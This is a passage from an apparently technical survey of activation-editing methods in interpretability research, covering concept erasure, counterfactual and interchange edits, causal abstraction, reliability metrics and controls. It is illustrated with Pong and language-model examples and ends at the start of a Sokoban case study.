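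1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable.
2. Project out the directions it reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Stop when no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

A second round may be necessary. Suppose the two heights vary independently around the same average of 5, with a variance of 9 for the ball and 3 for the paddle. After one projection, both units hold the average of the two heights. Because the ball's height varies more, a high average usually means a high ball, so the average still has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap. The second round removes the average too, leaving no information about the frame in either unit.

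INLP can remove directions needlessly in large networks too. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that in a test on gender in word vectors, random projections after the first eight rounds of INLP had much the same effect as further rounds.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, choose all the directions together. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a predictor with weights **θ**, which tries to make its error small, and an opponent that removes *k* directions with a projection *P* to make the error large:

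min over **θ**, max over *P*, of Σ ℓ(*y*ₙ, **θ** · *P***x**ₙ)

Here **x**ₙ is the *n*-th list of activations, *y*ₙ is the variable's true value and ℓ is the error. If the variable is a number and the error is squared, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction given by each unit's covariance with the variable. In the example, this direction is (9, −3), whereas INLP starts with (1, −1). Categorical variables have no such formula, so RLACE replaces the projections with a wider, convex set of matrices and alternates small steps for the two players. The researcher should choose the smallest *k* that makes the prediction as bad as possible.

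*LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activations. The smallest edit that achieves this is

**h**′ = **h** − *W*⁺*PW*(**h** − **μ**)

**μ** is the average activation, and *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* projects onto the directions that then correlate with the variable, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a single number, the formula reduces to

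**h**′ = **h** − **c** · (**β** · (**h** − **μ**)) / (**β** · **c**)

where **β** holds the weights of a least-squares probe and **c** the covariances. LEACE reads the variable along **β** but subtracts along **c**. In the example, (5, 2) becomes (2.75, 2.75). Both units now hold a quarter of the ball's height plus three quarters of the paddle's, a mixture that has no correlation with the gap. One direction was enough, and some information about the frame survives.

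The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. To remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so a researcher using only INLP would probably have looked for the effect in the wrong layer.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers, and the later layers of an agent are not linear. After INLP had removed gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a second stage, applied after LEACE, that tries to match the whole distribution of activations across classes, not just the averages. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a variable from every nonlinear reader without doing other damage, unless somebody knows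 in detail how the data arose.

The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this from removal within each class of a task. In Pong, the gap could be unreadable across all frames but still readable among those where the ball is approaching, when the gap matters most.

A further problem with numerical variables is that the probe still reads a definite value after the edit. Projecting out the gap makes the probe read zero, which means that the ball is level with the paddle. An agent that holds still after this edit may be responding correctly to a level ball. LEACE has the same problem, because it sets the reading to its average. Davies and Khakzar describe the same choice for whole components of a network, whose output researchers can set to zero or to its average over reference data. They prefer the average because later parts of the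 network may depend on receiving a typical value.

Removing information is a reasonable way to test whether it matters at all, provided the researcher also deletes random directions for comparison. But researchers can predict a particular action from a counterfactual edit, whereas removal lets them predict only that behaviour will get worse or stop depending on the variable. Canby and colleagues also found counterfactual edits far more reliable than removal.

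### Giving the variable a new value

AlterRep, from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, reuses the directions that INLP finds. It keeps the part of **h** that INLP would keep, **h**ᴺ, and pushes the rest to one side of every classifier's boundary:

**h**⁺ = **h**ᴺ + α Σ |**w** · **h**| **w**

**h**⁻ = **h**ᴺ − α Σ |**w** · **h**| **w**

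Each **w** is one of the directions, scaled to length one. With α = 1, any component on the wrong side of the boundary is reflected across it, and the others stay the same. Larger values push further. The researchers used eight directions and α = 4. AlterRep suits variables with two values, such as whether the ball is above or below the paddle, because it controls which side of the boundary the representation is on but not the exact value.

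They tested it on BERT with sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy". The verb after "love" should agree with "skater", but if the model took that verb to be inside the clause about the officers, it should choose a verb that agrees with "officers". Every layer encoded the clause's boundary, but only edits to the middle layers shifted the model's choice of verb as English grammar predicts.

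For a numerical variable, a researcher usually wants a specific value. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, look for the smallest change that raises a probe's score to a target *a*:

**h**′ = **h** + **p** · max(0, *a* − **p** · **h**) / |**p**|²

The max leaves **h** unchanged if its score is already high enough. Without the max, the formula raises or lowers the score to exactly *a*. If the probe chooses among several classes, the researchers also set the competing classes' scores to zero. They had to search for a good target score, since low values had little effect and high ones could make the agent act at random.

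An even simpler edit adds the probe's weights to the activations, **h**′ = **h** + α**p**, as Bush and colleagues did with α = 1. The final value then depends on the starting activations. For example, subtracting the gap probe once from (5, 2) gives (4, 3), which still puts the ball above the paddle.

Adding a vector can work very well if the network represents the variable linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They added a vector to its activations to change the represented colour of one disc, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position across 1,000 positions, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

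Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, had earlier edited the same network using a nonlinear probe, because their linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add. Instead, they repeatedly moved the activations down the gradient of the probe's loss *L* for the desired value *z*′:

**h** ← **h** − α · ∂*L*(probe(**h**), *z*′) / ∂**h**

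This worked about as well as Nanda and colleagues' method, with 0.12 errors. The linear edit became possible because Nanda and colleagues labelled discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to over 99%. The network had encoded a relation between the disc and the player. So when a linear edit fails, a relational label is worth trying before a more complicated probe.

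The gradient methods that Canby and colleagues tested limit how far the edit can go. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that changes every unit by the same amount ε:

**h**′ = **h** − ε · sign(∂*L* / ∂**h**)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Both methods work with any probe that has a gradient, so they are the natural choice when a linear probe can't read the variable. But researchers developed them to fool classifiers with tiny changes, and they may change the probe's output without changing anything the later layers respond to. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) treats an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's as a sign that the probe and the model are misaligned. Such an edit therefore isn't good evidence that the model ignores the variable.

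### Copying activations from another frame

An interchange edit copies in activations **h**ₛ from a source frame, either completely or only within a chosen subspace:

**h**′ = **h** + *P*(**h**ₛ − **h**)

Here *P* projects onto the subspace. If the source has the ball at 4 and the paddle at 5, copying only the gap's direction gives (3, 4), the same result as the smallest edit with a target gap of −1. The table shows every edit on the same frame.

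| Edit to (5, 2) | Ball's unit | Paddle's unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the probe | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| LEACE | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | −2.5 | 9.5 | −12 |
| Subtracting the probe once | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Smallest edit to a gap of −1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Copying the gap's direction | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Copying the whole layer | 4 | 5 | −1 |

AlterRep with α = 4 puts the ball below the bottom of the screen, so the agent's response would be hard to interpret. Copying the whole layer is the only edit here that guarantees activations from a real frame, but it also copies everything else about that frame.

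Interchange edits usually need matched inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. A researcher can make such a pair for the ball's height by editing the game's memory, but can't change the gap between the ball and the paddle without also moving one of them. The researcher can instead use two source frames with the same gap, one with the ball moved and one with the paddle moved. If the copied part encodes the gap, copying it from either frame should lead to the same action.

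Causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues' framework, generalises this kind of test. The researcher writes a small causal model of the agent, for example one in which the heights determine the gap and the gap determines the move, and assigns each variable to a part of the network. For a pair of frames, the researcher uses the small model to predict the move if the gap came from the source frame and everything else from the original. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by copying over the activations of the part assigned to the gap. The more often the two moves agree, the better the small model describes the network. Davies and Khakzar report that later versions learn a rotation of the activations to find the subspace that represents a variable, or use gradient edits instead of copying. They also note that studies so far had used toy models or edited only one layer, and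 that several causal models may fit the same behaviour.

### Editing a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder approximates **h** as a sum of directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by a strength *f*ᵢ. To change one feature's strength to *f*ᵢ′, the researcher adds only the difference:

**h**′ = **h** + (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ) · **d**ᵢ

This keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Setting *f*ᵢ′ to zero removes the feature, and multiplying it strengthens the feature. Davies and Khakzar cite an example in which researchers strengthened a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers to many unrelated questions.

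For most autoencoders, a strength of zero means the feature is absent, so removing it has a clearer meaning than removing a signed gap. But an autoencoder may divide the ball's height among several features, each active over part of the screen. Changing the encoded height would then require switching one feature off and another on. Davies and Khakzar note that such edits show that a feature contributes to the output, but not that it encodes the whole variable or that no other feature contributes as much.

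### Editing an agent that keeps playing

Experiments on language models often involve one edit and one prediction. An agent receives a new frame after each action, so the researcher must also decide how long to maintain the edit and which paths through the network it should cover.

If each layer receives only the output of the one before, a single edit to a whole layer covers every route to the action. Attention, memory and connections that skip layers can carry information around the edit. Li and colleagues expected an edit at one layer of Othello-GPT to be ineffective, because later layers would still receive unedited information from earlier moves. They therefore edited the last position at every layer from a chosen one onward. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) instead edits a single layer of the same kind of network.

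To remove a variable from every layer, the layers have to be edited in order, because editing one changes the input to the next. The *LEACE* procedure fits a new removal to each layer after editing the layers before it. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a language model, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. Editing every layer makes the old value less likely to remain in the network, but the result no longer shows which layer matters.

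The original value can also return over later time steps. Suppose an agent's memory of the ball's height is the average of its previous memory and the height in the latest frame. If the ball stays at 6 and the researcher changes the memory to 2, the memory becomes 4, 5 and then 5.5 over the next three steps. Unless the researcher repeats the edit, most of it is gone before the paddle has moved very far.

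Trained agents can rebuild their memory in a similar way. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) held the memory of simulated robots at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode. The robots performed poorly during those steps, then recovered to their usual reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their puzzle-playing agent usually formed a better plan once they stopped imposing a bad one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later identified a mechanism that could explain this. The agent extends its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, so it may be able to fill in a deleted step from either side.

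A one-off edit can still have a lasting effect if the next few observations don't reveal the old value. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes navigation agents that typically took about 250 steps to converge on a solution, but only about 50 when they started with the memory from a solved run. They also took about 50 steps when the researchers copied only the memory dimensions that a correlation analysis had picked out and randomised the rest. When the researchers randomised those dimensions and kept the others, the agents took about 250 steps again. New observations probably didn't overwrite the copied information because the agents could normally get it only by exploring.

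Repeatedly resetting an agent's memory shows whether the agent depends on it over a whole task. In *MemJev* (2026), a robot agent succeeded in 57.3% of test episodes. Success fell to 26.8% when researchers cleared its memory at every decision and rebuilt it from the last eight frames, and to 36.6% when they used the memory from another episode. The agent clearly depended on its memory, but these edits replace all of it, so they can't show which variable the agent needed.

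Editing one item in a network's memory may require the right scale as well as the right direction. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) examines a network that distinguishes the positions in a sequence by the scale of its activations. To replace one item, the researchers subtracted the old item's vector from the new one's, scaled the difference for that position, and added it to the network's activations. The same vector at the wrong scale could have changed a different item.

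A one-off edit is best for testing the next action, because the edited and unedited runs are identical until the edit. Testing longer behaviour requires repeated edits, and the researcher has to decide what to hold constant. Setting the network's value for the gap to +3 at every step should make the paddle climb to the top of the screen and stay there, while keeping its value for the ball's height 3 above the true height should make the paddle settle 3 above the ball. Bush and colleagues repeated one edit at every step and another only until the agent had acted on it.

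Once the edit changes an action, the edited and unedited runs receive different frames. Any later difference between them could come from the edit itself or from what the agent has seen since. Feeding both runs the same recorded frames would isolate the effect of the edit, but the agent's actions would then no longer affect what it sees.

### Following the model's own output

Most of these methods depend on a probe, and Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that this is a weakness. A probe imposes its own boundary on the activations, which may not be the one the model uses. It also needs labels and training for every new property. In some of their tests on a small model, the probes were only about 70% accurate, and the edits that relied on them became unstable. The objection is serious because equally accurate probes can point in different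 directions in activation space.

Their alternative, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), has no probe. Suppose a language model is about to continue "The key" with "is", and the researcher wants to change the subject's number from singular to plural. HDMI takes the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", called the margin *m*, and moves the activations up its gradient:

**h** ← **h** + α · ∂*m* / ∂**h**

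By default, it edits the final layer, where each word's score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is then the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is". Raising the score for "are" alone worked less well, because that can raise the score for "is" too.

Khorasani and colleagues used separately trained probes to measure the completeness and selectivity of the edits, and combined the two into a reliability score between 0 and 1. On sentences from Wikipedia, HDMI scored 0.87 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and less than 0.5 for FGSM and PGD. With the much smaller Pythia-70M, HDMI scored 0.89 and the best alternative scored 0.61. HDMI also did well on most tests of specific grammatical patterns, but on one test with Llama it scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96.

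These are good results for a method of control, but poor evidence that the model was using the subject's number, because HDMI optimizes its edit to change the output. At the final layer, *K* steps of size α raise the margin of "are" over "is" by exactly *K*α|**w**ₐᵣₑ − **w**ᵢₛ|², where **w**ₐᵣₑ and **w**ᵢₛ are the words' weights. With enough steps, "are" will score higher than "is" in any sentence, whatever the model computed earlier.

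Network *f* from the worked example shows the problem. Its output is *u*₁ − *u*₂ + *d*, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ both hold the displayed score and cancel. The gradient is (1, −1, 1), so one step of size 1 changes the hidden units from (2, 2, 3) to (3, 1, 4) and the output from 3 to 6. A probe on *u*₁ would now give a higher score, so this edit, like the earlier edit through *u*₁, would wrongly suggest that the agent uses the score.

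Khorasani and colleagues use separate probes to check whether the named property changed as well, which is a partial safeguard. At the final layer, however, a probe for the subject's number could succeed by detecting which verb the model is about to produce. Changing the verb would then automatically change the probe's output.

One of their failures shows how a word can change without the property it expresses changing. They also built a version of HDMI that adjusts earlier activations to make chosen later words more likely, and used it to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy. In the resulting text, the boy "took her own bag", and the next sentence began with "She". They interpret "She" as a sign that the model's internal value for gender had changed, but the model could have produced it just because "her" was already in the text.

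HDMI could still serve as a control. It shows that editing a layer can change the action and roughly how large the edit must be. If a probe-based edit of the same size has no effect, the researcher can at least rule out the explanation that the layer has no influence on the action.

An edit counts as evidence of use only if it produces behaviour it wasn't selected to produce. If a Pong agent steers by the ball's landing point, raising the network's internal value for that point from 1 to 7 should make the agent move up when the paddle is at 4 but keep moving down when the paddle is at 9. An edit that raises the agent's preference for "up" would push it up in both cases.

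## Checking that the change was complete and specific

Researchers can miss that an agent uses a variable if their edit leaves part of the variable's old value in place. An edit can also change other variables, which can make an unused variable look important. Suppose a researcher edits a Pong agent's value for the ball's vertical velocity, and the edit also shifts its value for the ball's height. An agent that steers only by height will move differently, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it uses velocity. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of the old value remains and how much other variables changed before they interpret the agent's action.

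### Validation probes

The probe that guided an edit can't be used to evaluate it fairly, because the edit was meant to change that probe's output. Canby and colleagues therefore train validation probes on separate data and use them only to read activations before and after the edit. They choose training data in which the variables are independent. If two variables were correlated, a validation probe for one could rely on the other, and would then show damage to the wrong variable. They leave such correlations in the data for the probes that make the edits, because researchers can't always remove them in practice.

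A validation probe returns a probability for each value of a variable. Completeness compares these probabilities after the edit, *P̂*, with the probabilities *Q* that a perfect edit would produce:

*c* = 1 − δ(*P̂*, *Q*)

Here δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a counterfactual edit, *Q* gives the new value a probability of 1. If the researcher changes a subject from singular to plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For a removal edit, *Q* gives all *k* values the same probability. The distance then can't exceed 1 − 1/*k*, so the formula rescales it:

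*c* = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) · δ(*P̂*, *Q*)

Selectivity compares the probabilities for some other variable *j* before and after the edit:

*s* = 1 − δ(*P̂*ⱼ, *P*ⱼ) / *m*, where *m* = max(1 − min *P*ⱼ, max *P*ⱼ)

The divisor *m* is the largest distance any edit could cause from that starting point. If a two-valued variable's probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2, *m* is 0.9, and selectivity is about 0.78.

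Averaged over the test data, these scores become *C* and *S*. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

An edit that does nothing has a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1. The ordinary average of these two scores is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.

### The comparison on BERT

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with a blank in place of the verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target variable was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"). The other variable was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), which doesn't affect the verb form in English. Without edits, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.6% of the time. The validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% accurate for the other noun.

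The table gives the results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. AutoAttack combines several gradient-based attacks.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
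| PGD | counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For AlterRep, the harmonic mean is 2 × 1.00 × 0.716 / (1.00 + 0.716) = 0.83.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from what they do with the classifiers' directions, and perhaps partly from how the formula scores removal. With two possible values, INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave its top prediction a probability of about 0.83 on average. The formula doesn't account for whether that prediction was correct. If the probe predicted "singular" with certainty for every edited sentence, it would be getting no information about the subject from the activations, yet completeness would be zero.

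Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of removing a feature. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the probes' training data included no activations without grammatical number.

The ranking changes in earlier layers. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. PGD and FGSM at layer 4 had the highest scores of any method at any layer. A researcher who chose a method from the final-layer table would therefore choose the wrong one for most of the network.

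More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb form more. At most strengths, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time. The gradient methods could cause as many errors, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. Selectivity had fallen further at those strengths, so the gradient methods' largest effects on behaviour give the weakest evidence that BERT uses the subject's number.

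These results come from one older model and two properties with two values each. Selectivity covers only the probed properties, so damage to anything else goes unnoticed. The validation probes were also trained only on unedited activations, so their readings of edited ones may be wrong. The ranking also changed when Khorasani and colleagues applied the same measures to other models, with AlterRep more reliable than FGSM on Llama-3-8B but less reliable on Pythia-70M. Anyone who edits an agent will therefore have to measure reliability on that agent.

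A relational variable also makes it harder to train the validation probes. In Pong, the gap *G* is the ball's height *B* minus the paddle's height *P*, so

Var(*G*) = Cov(*G*, *B*) − Cov(*G*, *P*)

The researcher needs two sets of frames, one in which the gap is independent of the ball's height and one in which it is independent of the paddle's. One set is not enough because if the gap were independent of both heights, its covariance with each would be zero and the gap could never vary.

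Here, a perfectly selective edit also produces a combination of values that no frame can produce. Suppose the ball is at height 5 and the paddle at height 2, and an edit sets the gap to −1 without changing either height. The validation probes will then read 5, 2 and −1.

### Activations that no frame produces

Isolating the gap requires an impossible combination like this one, so the impossibility alone isn't a reason to reject the edit. The edit's validity depends on how the later layers respond. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the network's behaviour, and pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway. Such a pathway may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, or it may change behaviour only in situations the researcher didn't test.

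Copying a value from a real frame can still create an unusual combination of values. If a researcher copies in the ball's height from another frame of Pong and leaves the enemy paddle's height unchanged, the two heights will differ in a way they almost never do in play. An agent that ignores the enemy won't be affected by the mismatch. Another agent might have a unit that becomes active only when the heights are mismatched, and that unit could move the agent's own paddle.

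Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case of this in the language model GPT-2 Small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to somebody, and the model should name the recipient, "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model passes on information about the order of the names, and one block of hidden units in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues searched that block with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction in the activations, chosen so that copying activations along it changes the output as desired. They ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

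| What they copied from a sentence with the names in the other order | Fall in preference for the correct name | How often the wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
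| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole block slightly strengthened the correct preference, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read eliminated most of this effect. For a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect survived the same removal, and the researchers accepted that direction as sound after further experiments on the mechanism.

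In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about representations spread over many units. They apply the test to Makelov and colleagues' own three-unit network, in which the third unit carries the signal. Copying that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 correctly gives an output of 5. After they remove the disconnected part of the direction, the output is only 1.8, so the test seems to reject a direction that everyone agrees is sound.

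That calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction to length one, whereas an ordinary copy along a direction does. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their point, but copying along the rescaled direction gives 5 again, and it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The network's only output depends on one direction, so removing everything that doesn't affect the output leaves the same direction in both cases. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

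Their other, better objection is that the learned direction in the hidden block made the wrong name win only 4.2% of the time. They often see success rates near 85% in their own studies, so they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component responsible for half of the preference still matters, since three such components together would reverse the answer. Neither argument explains away the first row of the table. The block doesn't normally push towards the wrong name at all, so the 46.7% can't be its normal contribution.

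However, part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole without being misleading. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept, for example, had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective. The usual DAS objective rewards any increase in the desired output, so training keeps strengthening the direction's effect after it has matched the effect the network produces by itself. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the network's own effect.

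They also mapped six small language models, region by region and layer by layer. Copying the whole state had no clear effect on the answer at 4,630 places, yet ordinary DAS found a direction with a clear effect at 4,300 of them. To make the same comparison in an agent, one would copy the whole layer from a frame with a different gap and measure how much the action probabilities change. If copying the whole layer has no effect, a learned direction that moves the paddle is poor evidence that the agent uses that layer.

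### Maps that can fit anything

Choosing a direction is a special case of choosing an alignment map, which causal abstraction needs to translate between activations and the variables of the researcher's small causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network fits any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

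The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. A flexible map can then identify the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the small model contains, and output new activations that lead to the required answer. In that case, the map performs all the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

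Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. On the task with Mary and John, their maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the proof, but the researcher must then assume that the network stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption, since its authors knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But they cite small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations, and many game-playing agents are small recurrent networks. The BERT results also cast some doubt on the assumption, because edits through nonlinear probes did better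 in most layers.

A linear map can also give misleading results. CausalGym, a benchmark paper quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz, reports that DAS found effects "even when the model has just been initialised". An untrained copy of the agent is therefore as useful a control for these maps as it is for probes. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training went on, so how complex a map has to be may be informative even when its final score isn't.

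### Control edits

The usual control for an edit is a change of equal size in a random direction. This can be too weak a test, because a network may barely respond to a random change. Copying from an unrelated donor, a real run that differs in something other than the target variable, is often a harder test.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran both kinds of control on the language model Qwen3.5-4B in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. The model reasoned in writing about several candidate answers. Just before it named one candidate, B, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with activations from elsewhere in the same text and recorded which candidate it named next.

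| Source of the new activations | Named another candidate, C | Named B as before |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Just before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| A random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| Just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of equal size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

Almost any copied activations would have looked effective compared with noise. The random positions stopped the model from naming B nearly half the time, but they seldom made it name C. Counting only the predicted change therefore gives much stronger evidence (70% against 9%) than counting every change (72% against 48%). Han and colleagues add that the result is close to what we should expect, since the activations just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to write it. The model's final answer hardly ever changed (0.5% of the time, against 0.3% without an edit).

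Han and colleagues had first tried a different edit, which pushed the activations in the direction that raised a probe's preference for a chosen candidate. Before running it, they decided to interpret the results only if the same push, applied where the model writes its answer, changed the answer. It changed none of 400 answers. The push did reach the network, because it altered the next word in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. They declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the variable. This was the right decision, because without the check, a push that was too weak or badly aimed could have been mistaken for evidence that the model ignores the variable.

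Setting the pass mark beforehand matters for positive results too, because someone who tries every layer, several strengths and many directions will probably find a combination that appears to work.

A dose curve, which measures an effect at several strengths, makes it harder to be misled by one lucky setting. Han and colleagues used one to test whether their probe could detect a signal for the final answer. They added a known signal at full strength, a tenth and about a thirtieth, and the probe's accuracy was 98%, 32% and 25%, compared with 22% with no added signal and 19% by chance. Edits can be tested the same way. In Pong, a researcher could lower the agent's internal gap from +3 to −3 in small steps. An agent that uses the gap to steer should switch from moving up to moving down near zero, whatever the gap was in the original frame. If the switch depends instead on the size of the edit,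 the edit may only be disturbing the network.

The agent's behaviour should also remain coherent. A Pong agent that jitters, or chooses the same action on every frame, isn't pursuing a different gap. An edit that sets the variable to the value it already has should leave play unchanged. If it doesn't, the editing procedure is itself disrupting the agent. Khorasani and colleagues had this kind of problem when they fed a language model weighted averages of word vectors instead of single words. Its text soon lost fluency, even when they hadn't edited any hidden activations.

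An experiment that deletes a sparse autoencoder's feature should also check that the feature was active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network that compresses 32 known inputs into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. The better autoencoder had a direction closely matching each of the 22. Two of these features had almost perfect directions (cosine similarity above 0.999) but never became active in 500 samples that contained their input, so deleting them changed nothing. Forcing them on with the correct sign raised the intended outputs 203 and 310 times as much as it changed the average other output.

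Both cases have the same cause. The toy network had stored two inputs as opposite directions on one axis, and the autoencoder learned a single feature for that axis. The autoencoder's features cannot be negative, so this one responded to one input and stayed at zero for the other.

Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of features that pass the usual matching standard can be inert in this way. But that figure counts all 22 matches in a deliberately poor autoencoder, and most of those matches were too weak to pass. In a rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inert. Bal also applied a looser standard to a published autoencoder for GPT-2, where 1 of 7 matched features was inert. Those samples are too small to give a rate, but the toy case shows that deleting a well-matched direction can have no effect.

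A Pong agent could easily have a pair of features that are never active together, since the ball can't be above and below the paddle at once. If the autoencoder has a feature for "above" but none for "below", deleting that feature on frames where the ball is below will have no effect, even if the agent steers by the gap between ball and paddle on every frame. Before deleting a feature, the researcher should count the test frames on which it is active.

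## A full test on an agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box stands on a target. Two research teams have run the whole procedure on Sokoban agents, from choosing a variable to editing it and observing the agent's behavior. For one variable, their results seem to contradict each other. Bush and colleagues edited it and changed the agent's route in at least 90% of their tests, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited a very similar variable and changed the agent's move only 7% of the time.

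### The puzzle and the network

Each level is an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. When the agent steps into a box, the box moves one square ahead of it, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

Both teams used the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board and holding 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. At every tick, each layer updates each square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. After the third tick, the network converts its memory into a move.

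This network has no built-in model of the game's rules or search procedure. Yet it solves more levels when researchers make it wait a few steps before its first move, even though its input doesn't change during the wait. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, waiting six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Planning would explain this, but so might another use of the extra computation, so both teams looked for plans in the network's activations.

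Bush and colleagues trained an agent on 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate agent on 2 billion moves, and it solved 99.3%.

### Two variables about the future

Bush and colleagues defined two variables for each square, rather than for each object. One is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either variable is "never" if the event won't happen again before the level ends.

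In a row of five squares, the agent starts on square 1, with a box on square 3 and a target on square 5. The agent walks right and pushes the box two squares to the target.

| Square | 1 (agent) | 2 (empty) | 3 (box) | 4 (empty) | 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent will next enter from | never | left | left | left | never |
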